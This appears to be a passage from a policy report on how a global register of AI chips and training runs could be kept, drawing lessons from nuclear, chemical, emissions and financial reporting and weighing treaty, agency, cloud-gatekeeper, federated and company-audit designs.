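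Firms first received a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, which is the same in every country. International guidance on a common code for each trade followed in 2017, eight years after the G20's decision. Both sides of a trade have to use the same code, so the rules must also determine which side creates it. Even so, European regulators have found many trades for which the two sides' reports don't match. A shared run number for compute would need a similar rule. The developer is the obvious choice to create the number, because only the developer knows about every site.

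### Bank lending

The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, publishes statistics on international bank lending. Commercial banks report their international lending to a national authority, usually the central bank, which sends totals to Basel. The results are published in two sets. The locational statistics count lending by the country of the banking office and include business between offices of the same group. The consolidated statistics treat each banking group as a single lender and count its lending by the country of its headquarters.

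Suppose a German bank sends $100 million to its London branch, which lends the money to a company in Brazil:

| | Locational statistics | Consolidated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $100 million lent to the United Kingdom | $100 million lent to Brazil |
| United Kingdom | $100 million lent to Brazil | nothing |
| Total | $200 million | $100 million |

Both totals are right. The money crossed two borders, which matters to someone studying how funds move through London. But only one outside borrower received a loan, and if that company fails, the German bank bears the loss.

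The second set grew out of a problem like the one with chips. In the 1970s, banks did more and more business through offshore financial centres, and a count by location no longer showed which countries' banks were taking the risks. Central banks therefore asked commercial banks to combine their offshore business with that of their head offices. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (Aldasoro, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) still uses the count by nationality to show who ultimately borrows and lends offshore. Chip statistics would need a third set, by user, to show who rents the chips.

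The BIS publishes useful figures without data from every country. Its *国际清算银行国际银行统计数据和全球流动性指标(截至2025年6月底)* records that Malaysia joined the consolidated statistics, the first country to do so since Korea in 2012. Cross-border bank credit reached $38 trillion at the end of 2025, and BIS (2026) found that it grew by 11% in the year to March 2026.

These figures also change after publication. According to a note on revisions by BIS (2026), new reporting countries and new methods cause breaks in the series, and the latest statistics include some data repeated from earlier quarters. Repeating old data causes little error when the total grows by 11% a year, but it would cause much more in a count of chips, because their total has more than doubled in a year.

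### What had to be in place first

The five systems started with different pieces:

| System | In place early | Late or still incomplete | Sign of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | national accounts, reports of single transactions, inspectors | matching batch names across borders | software matched about 25% of foreign transfers in 2016 |
| Chemicals | list of chemicals, thresholds, inspectors | meaning of "import" and "export", records of single shipments | discrepancies in 70% of transfers above the threshold |
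| Greenhouse gases | common manual, counting by location | a rule for ships and aircraft, matching of traded reductions | gap of several billion tonnes a year for land |
| Derivatives | duty to report each contract | common identifiers, legal routes for sharing | 25 repositories and no overall view in 2014 |
| Bank lending | two clearly defined counting bases | data from all countries | regular revisions, some repeated figures |

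National records of bank lending and emissions add up to usable totals even though nobody matches most of the individual entries. Both systems have a clear counting basis, and most users want to know how large the total is and whether it is growing, so an error of a few per cent seldom matters. A world total of chips for the same purpose would probably need little more than an agreed counting basis, a common date and a conversion table.

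Nuclear and chemical inspectors look for exceptions, so they need two records of each transfer and staff with time to investigate when the records differ. The OPCW has a treaty, almost universal membership, a central office and, since 2008, a definition, yet the records of most of the larger transfers still don't match. Founding a global body evidently doesn't make national figures consistent. But without the OPCW's comparison, each state would keep trusting its own figures and nobody would know how inconsistent they are.

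Governments required reports of derivatives trades, and let each jurisdiction design its own forms, years before they agreed on a common code for trades. That order was awkward, and the compute laws of the EU and the American states are heading the same way. But so few models are above the thresholds that adding a shared number for each training run now would take very little work.

### Where chips differ from uranium

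Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. A plant can lose track of 80 kilograms of plutonium through measurement error alone, but the chips in a 72-chip rack can be counted exactly. Chips are more like sealed fuel assemblies, which nuclear inspectors count one by one and identify by number. A register could also get nearly exact production figures from the few chip designers, whereas the OPCW's members have 5,502 declarable industrial facilities in 80 countries.

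The later entries would be harder to keep accurate than the IAEA's. Uranium is radioactive, and inspectors can find traces of it on a wiped surface years after someone has moved it, whereas chips leave no such traces. Most countries also forbid people to hold significant amounts of nuclear material without a licence, while companies buy, resell and scrap chips as ordinary goods. A thief can also take the chips out of a server and leave behind the casing with its serial number.

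A chip register would need to record who uses the chips remotely. The IAEA has never needed such a record for uranium, because uranium is useful only to someone who has it.

### Where training runs differ from all five

A training run leaves no physical object for an inspector to count or weigh, only a model file that shows the number of parameters but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. By the formula given earlier, training a model with 500 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^25 FLOP on 20 trillion. The first figure is below the EU's threshold and the second is six times the threshold, but the two model files would be the same size.

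The accounting rules also determine what counts as the run. Two officials who apply different rules to Northlake's second project will enter 6 × 10^25 and 21 × 10^25 FLOP, and measuring more carefully won't bring the figures closer together. Uranium accounting has less of this problem, because two competent inspectors who weigh the same drum will get almost the same answer.

Emissions figures are the closest parallel in how they are calculated, because states multiply the amount of an activity by a conversion factor, much as a developer multiplies chip-hours by speed and utilisation. Scientists can check whether the world's total emissions figure is plausible by measuring greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but FLOP don't accumulate anywhere they could be measured. Electricity meters are the nearest equivalent, but they only put an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done,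 and they can't separate training from answering customers' questions, which uses power on the same chips.

A training run on rented chips also resembles a derivative in that it has two parties, and both keep records because money changes hands. The provider's invoices can be checked against the developer's register entry, just as a shipper's reports can be checked against a receiver's. This would work for much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent most of it.

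It wouldn't work for Google's own models, because when Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no customer or invoice. The only other detailed record is the machines' activity log, which Google also keeps. To confirm such an entry, an inspector would have to examine the logs on site or take readings from equipment Google doesn't control.

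## Who could keep a global register

If a register entry is based only on a company's own logs, someone outside the company has to check it. Proposals for a global register assign this checking to very different bodies, from a treaty organisation with inspectors to a research group that runs a website.

| Design | What it records | Where the data sits | Who inspects | Why states would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
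| Directory of chip owners | every advanced chip and its owner | one international office | the office's auditors | access to new chips |
| Treaty body | chips, data centres and training runs | the treaty body and its members | inspectors, plus members' own intelligence agencies | assurance about rivals, fear of sanctions |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | use of large data centres | national regulators, who report to the agency | national auditors, later the agency | permission to import chips |
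| Certification of countries | whether a country's rules and checks meet a standard | national regulators | reviewers who assess the regulators | trade with other certified countries |
| Federated ledgers | national totals | national regulators | each state at home | little to reveal |
| Published statistics | totals and estimates | a public database | nobody | useful figures at low cost |

### One directory of chip owners

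In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, who devised the snapshot method described earlier, also proposed an international directory of chip owners. It could work much like a land registry. The manufacturer would file each chip's number when it leaves the factory. The buyer would have to confirm each sale, because otherwise a smuggler could claim to have sold 1,000 chips to a company that never received them. Cloud companies would also report large rentals, since otherwise the directory would show Amazon as the holder of chips that Anthropic uses.

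Small buyers need a separate rule, since some chips that can train models also run video games. The office could record the sale to a small owner and then stop tracking the chip. A large company that later bought the chip would have to enter it in the register again. Smugglers could exploit this rule by buying through hundreds of small customers, so auditors would need to check shops that sell an unusually large number of chips.

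A refundable deposit could encourage owners to keep their entries up to date. Suppose the manufacturer pays 5% of the price into a fund, or $1,500 on a $30,000 chip, and the registered owner gets back $300 a year for five years. An owner who forgets to register loses money, and the office can look for the chips whose deposits go unclaimed. Only the few countries where companies design and make AI chips would have to impose the deposit. But a smuggler could treat the $1,500 as a business expense, so the scheme would be less effective against smugglers than against careless owners.

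Spies and saboteurs would want a list of who owns every chip and where it is kept. For the largest data centres, the list would add little to what is already public. Epoch AI's public map shows many of these sites, and the IAEA likewise publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. The danger is greater for smaller sites and for records of who rents what. The international office could hold only the owner and country of each chip and leave the address with the national authority. But it would then have to ask that authority for the address before every inspection, which would give a dishonest government time to prepare.

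### A treaty that limits training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a body with much stronger powers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

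These limits are very low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned both. The three internet runs in the earlier table fall between the two limits, so their organisers would have needed permission.

To enforce the limits, member states would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new chips from the factory. Police and intelligence agencies would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity data, tips from employees and short-notice inspections. Sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents could stay unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small site could therefore complete a run that legally needs approval while unmonitored, but could hardly complete a banned one.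 Twenty such sites training together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, or longer if slow connections held them back, so inspectors would also have to look for small sites that train together.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Both countries would also keep their own means of verification, since neither is likely to rely on an official it doesn't control. Other states would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or because the coalition threatened them with sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls.

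This design concentrates a great deal of power, because the same body would keep the records, set the limits and restrict some kinds of AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could enable some forms of authoritarian abuse, could expose sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the alternative, a race to superintelligence, far more dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction has little reason to accept them.

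States could adopt the record without the ban. A narrower treaty could list the entries that the keeper may request, forbid any other use of them and require every member's consent to change the list. But its rules would quickly become outdated. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year, and members might not agree on a new definition before the next generation of chips arrived.

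*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the research group AI Futures Project, also relies on international monitoring of chips. According to backslashN's summary of the plan, researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Watching every such cluster becomes harder as strong models need less compute.

### An agency that checks national regulators

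*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, starts with national regulators. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive regular, anonymised reports of how much the chips are used. They could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors would learn whether a chip is in use, but not what it is calculating.

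An International AI Agency would then make the national systems compatible and monitor them. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which in 2024 linked ten countries and the EU's AI Office. The agency would begin by testing models and only later try inspecting data centres. This order would let governments see how well the agency kept secrets before they let it into a data centre.

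Countries would join to get the most advanced chips, which a companion treaty would bar them from importing without a certified system. The threat is credible because few companies make these chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas the goods on the international list of sensitive nuclear exports have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The threat is weaker against China, which makes some of its own AI chips.

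The number of sites to inspect is manageable for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size needs about 32,000 H100s. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, at most 1,250 sites could each hold that many, and the true number is much lower because the biggest sites hold far more. The IAEA already visits over 1,300 sites. At 10^25 FLOP the maximum rises to 12,500 sites, which would require a much larger inspectorate or a lot of remote checking.

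Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement in 2023, in which an international organisation certifies countries rather than companies. Its reviewers would assess whether a country's rules and regulators meet an agreed standard, much as international aviation auditors assess national aviation authorities. Certified countries could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to buy products made with those countries' AI. The organisation wouldn't need to see register entries, so it would hold few secrets worth stealing. But without those entries it couldn't recognise a training run split between two certified countries, so the standard would have to require their regulators to use shared run numbers and answer each other's queries.

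Trager and colleagues confine their scheme to civilian AI. Few governments would open military computing to foreign inspectors, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise exempts the recognised nuclear powers' weapons from inspection. Even a small exemption matters. If armed forces held 2% of a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, those 800,000 could complete 25 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Companies with defence contracts would also be tempted to move ordinary work under those contracts.

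Governments could declare their military chips as a single number, without disclosing where the chips are or what they are used for. The number would go on a separate line, as fuel sold to international ships does in greenhouse gas inventories. Manufacturers' sales records would provide a rough check. The world total would then be about right, but other countries would still know nothing about military training runs.

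### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives compute providers the central role. The board's members are independent scientists, and their brief does not state the UN's position. In the model it describes, a developer notifies its own government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the provider checks for this notice before renting out the chips. The register would then have an entry before the run starts, and both the provider and the government or international body would know about it.

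Participating countries could restrict large rentals to certified developers, which would give developers a commercial reason to comply. The scheme would cover most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but Google is both the provider and the developer for its own models. The brief warns that developers can get around checks that depend on a chip's location or shipment by renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. Chips for training are available in at least 24 countries, so a developer would have alternatives. Rules that also cover the foreign operations of American and Chinese cloud companies would close off many of them.

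A small legal change would turn this register into a licensing system. Once providers may not serve a developer without a certificate, whoever issues certificates can decide who may train large models. States that want licensing would welcome this change, but others could prevent it by requiring the office to issue a receipt automatically for every complete notice. A government that wanted to stop a run would then have to use a separate law and defend its decision in court.

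For sites where the owner is also the developer, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that inspectors could add to existing equipment. The meters would measure the chips' electricity use and the traffic between chips, and would show any tampering with the meters themselves. These readings would provide outside evidence, which Google's own logs do not. They can't reveal the content of a calculation, which protects trade secrets but also makes it harder to tell training from other work.

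More advanced checks built into the chips may not work. Expert estimates in the brief range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even $50 million would be only about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so feasibility is a bigger worry than cost. Notices and self-reporting need no new hardware, and the board suggests starting with such methods.

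### Ledgers that share only totals

States could also keep every entry in their national registers and exchange only sums. The Financial Stability Board's federated option for derivatives data let authorities search records held elsewhere. A stricter version would let them calculate a world total without seeing each other's entries or even national totals.

A standard technique from cryptography makes this possible. Suppose three countries hold 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 chips. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to the true figure, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. In thousands:

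| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | True holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 120 | 710 | −330 | 500 |
| Country B | 450 | −90 | −60 | 300 |
| Country C | −200 | 310 | 90 | 200 |
| Sum | 370 | 930 | −300 | 1,000 |

Each country publishes only the sum of the parts it received, which is 370 for A. The three published numbers add up to a million chips, although no country has seen another's holdings. A can work out that B and C have 500,000 chips between them, but not how many each has.

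The method can't detect false figures. It also counts a batch of chips twice if two countries enter it under different counting bases. To find duplicates, the countries would have to compare serial numbers without revealing them. Replacing each number with a fixed code isn't safe if serial numbers follow a known pattern, because a spy could encode every possible number and look for matches. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a more suitable tool, confidential computing. Two parties run a program they have both reviewed, using data that each keeps private, and learn only the result. The board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack by a state.

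Federated totals require so little of governments that rivals might accept them, but each government gets a number it can't check. That number may be enough for discussing broad trends, but not for a deal in which one side limits its own training because it trusts the other's figures.

### Statistics as a starting point

Compiling global statistics doesn't require the consent of every government. The OECD already counts cloud regions with AI chips, and it could ask its members for national totals under one definition, as the Bank for International Settlements does for bank loans. China isn't a member, so the OECD would need outside estimates for the country many of its members most want to know about.

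Epoch AI keeps databases of chip sales, owners and users. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the users database covers five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division.

No government can veto the researchers' estimates, and anyone can criticise their method. But the researchers can't demand serial numbers or enter a data centre, and a company that disliked their estimates could publish less. A statistical office that collected confidential returns from manufacturers and published only totals would count chips much more accurately, without needing inspectors abroad.

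### Accounts that companies keep themselves

AI companies have the most detailed records, and some have begun to publish parts of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

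About 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and ability, as well as compute for filters that detect misuse. The company also pointed out that safety research often needs less compute than training does, so the share is a poor measure of effort.

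The 6% figure is a problem for a register because it is a share of compute, not an amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* notes that the figures describe how resources were divided within Anthropic's AI research. A company could double its chips and report the same percentage. The figure also covers a single week, and nobody outside Anthropic checked the calculation. IT之家 reports that the company considers its measures prototypes, and that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification.

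Anthropic has also reported a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, in its filing for a share listing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Companies have strong legal reasons to get such filings right, but a dollar figure gives only a rough idea of how many chips a company used. The whole sum would have rented about a million H100s for six months at $2 an hour each, or about 680,000 at $3.

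The scheme that Dean and Larsen published in November would produce better records. Each entry in a company's database would list the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time window, the user and, for research, the code and data. The company would convert all chips to one unit, such as H100-hours, and publish the conversion rates. In one example, the published result looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
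|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Filters that detect misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

Each disclosure would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not making models more capable, and explain any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to start in the safety frameworks that California requires and to move as soon as possible into financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

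Dean and Larsen's 6% error is a target for an audit with extra safeguards, not the result of a trial, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. An error of that size would be good for measuring how a company divides its compute, but it is too large for finding hidden runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used at least 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. A 6% error would be 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly four runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 90 days.

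Much of the remaining uncertainty is about which work makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't escape by relabeling their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they leave out activities that need little computing. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest but would discourage safety research. A global register of chips could use this simplest definition, because a chip belongs in the total however it is used, but a register of training runs still has to separate training from other work.

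### Trade secrets and outside auditors

Companies may object that auditors will learn too much, or that publication will help their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such concerns can affect what an auditor publishes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence.

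A compute audit could follow the same pattern more easily. The auditor would see the logs and publish only a few totals, which reveal far less than research results do. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so it would help if a government, rather than the company, chose or paid the auditor. Listing each stage of training separately, as the earlier solution to double counting requires, would reveal more about a developer's methods. The national regulator could keep those details, while the international record held only the run number and the total.

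An auditor also needs to know whether the logs are complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates checking that the visible compute went where the company says from checking that there is no other compute. Even a perfect audit of one data centre would miss a second model trained elsewhere. Lifland therefore thinks auditors must verify the company's chip inventory in nearly every scheme for slowing AI development, even one that only requires safety measures.

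### What company accounts leave out

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even perfect accounts from all five would therefore miss more than 10 million H100-equivalents. That remainder includes the compute used by cloud companies' other customers, smaller developers and governments, as well as almost all of China's compute.

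Companies would also need to count chips in the same way, or the chips that Anthropic rents from Google could appear in both accounts. If each company reports only the chips it uses, idle chips that nobody has rented go uncounted unless the owner reports them.

Some of the computing a company uses for AI research may belong to another company. In Lifland's example, a developer does its research with another company's publicly available model, and that company's account records the computing as ordinary customer use. An auditor who sees only one company's logs cannot connect that computing to the developer's research, but someone who could compare both accounts might at least notice an unusually large customer.

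Company accounts would be most useful if auditors could check them against records kept by their suppliers. Manufacturers know how many chips they sold to each customer, and cloud providers know how many they rented out. If a developer reports 500,000 H100-equivalents but its suppliers' records add up to 600,000, the auditor can ask about the other 100,000. A national regulator could compare these records for companies and suppliers in its own country. If a developer uses providers in several countries, someone needs access to records from all of them.

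### Whether the United States and China would take part

A register without the United States would miss about 72% of AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate of where chips are. A register without China would miss about 10%, or 4 million of 40 million H100-equivalents. Outside estimates could replace China's missing figures, but they could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so China's true total could be anywhere from 2.7 million to 6 million.

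American officials might fear that a register would expose the country's lead or be a first step towards giving it up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has a large enough lead even to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that matters more as AI does more of the work. If that is right, the lead is certainly large enough for the country to report some totals. But because most large developers are American, the United States would give away more information than it received, and it would want something else in return, such as inspections inside China.

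China has a reason to join because it would learn about most of the world's largest runs and disclose less in return. But a full chip ledger would expose smuggled chips, and the main incentive in Belfield's design, access to the best American chips, may not be available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the United States withholds its best chips whether or not China reports, they give China no incentive to report. The remaining incentives are a say in the rules and assurance about American runs, which a government that fears losing a race may value highly.

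Either country could start with domestic audits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third-party auditors with extensive access check how American companies divide their compute, for example to confirm that at least 70% serves outside customers. It also recommends moving to international rules as early as possible. Domestic audits don't depend on an agreement with China, and they would develop the methods and train the staff that a shared system needs. They would also give later negotiators real American figures to offer.

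### What governments have agreed

By December 2026, governments had agreed to much smaller steps than a global register. In September, the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Either government could use it to warn the other about a dangerous training run, but it doesn't require either to keep a list of runs.

In the United States, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. According to Amodei, it calls for something close to Anthropic's plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

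None of these commitments gives an international body a record of chips or training runs. The accord could still produce useful data, because the six companies include Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and several of the largest users. If the January standards required the auditors to check chip sales and compute logs using the same method, the United States could compare what Nvidia sold with the chips the other five companies report having.
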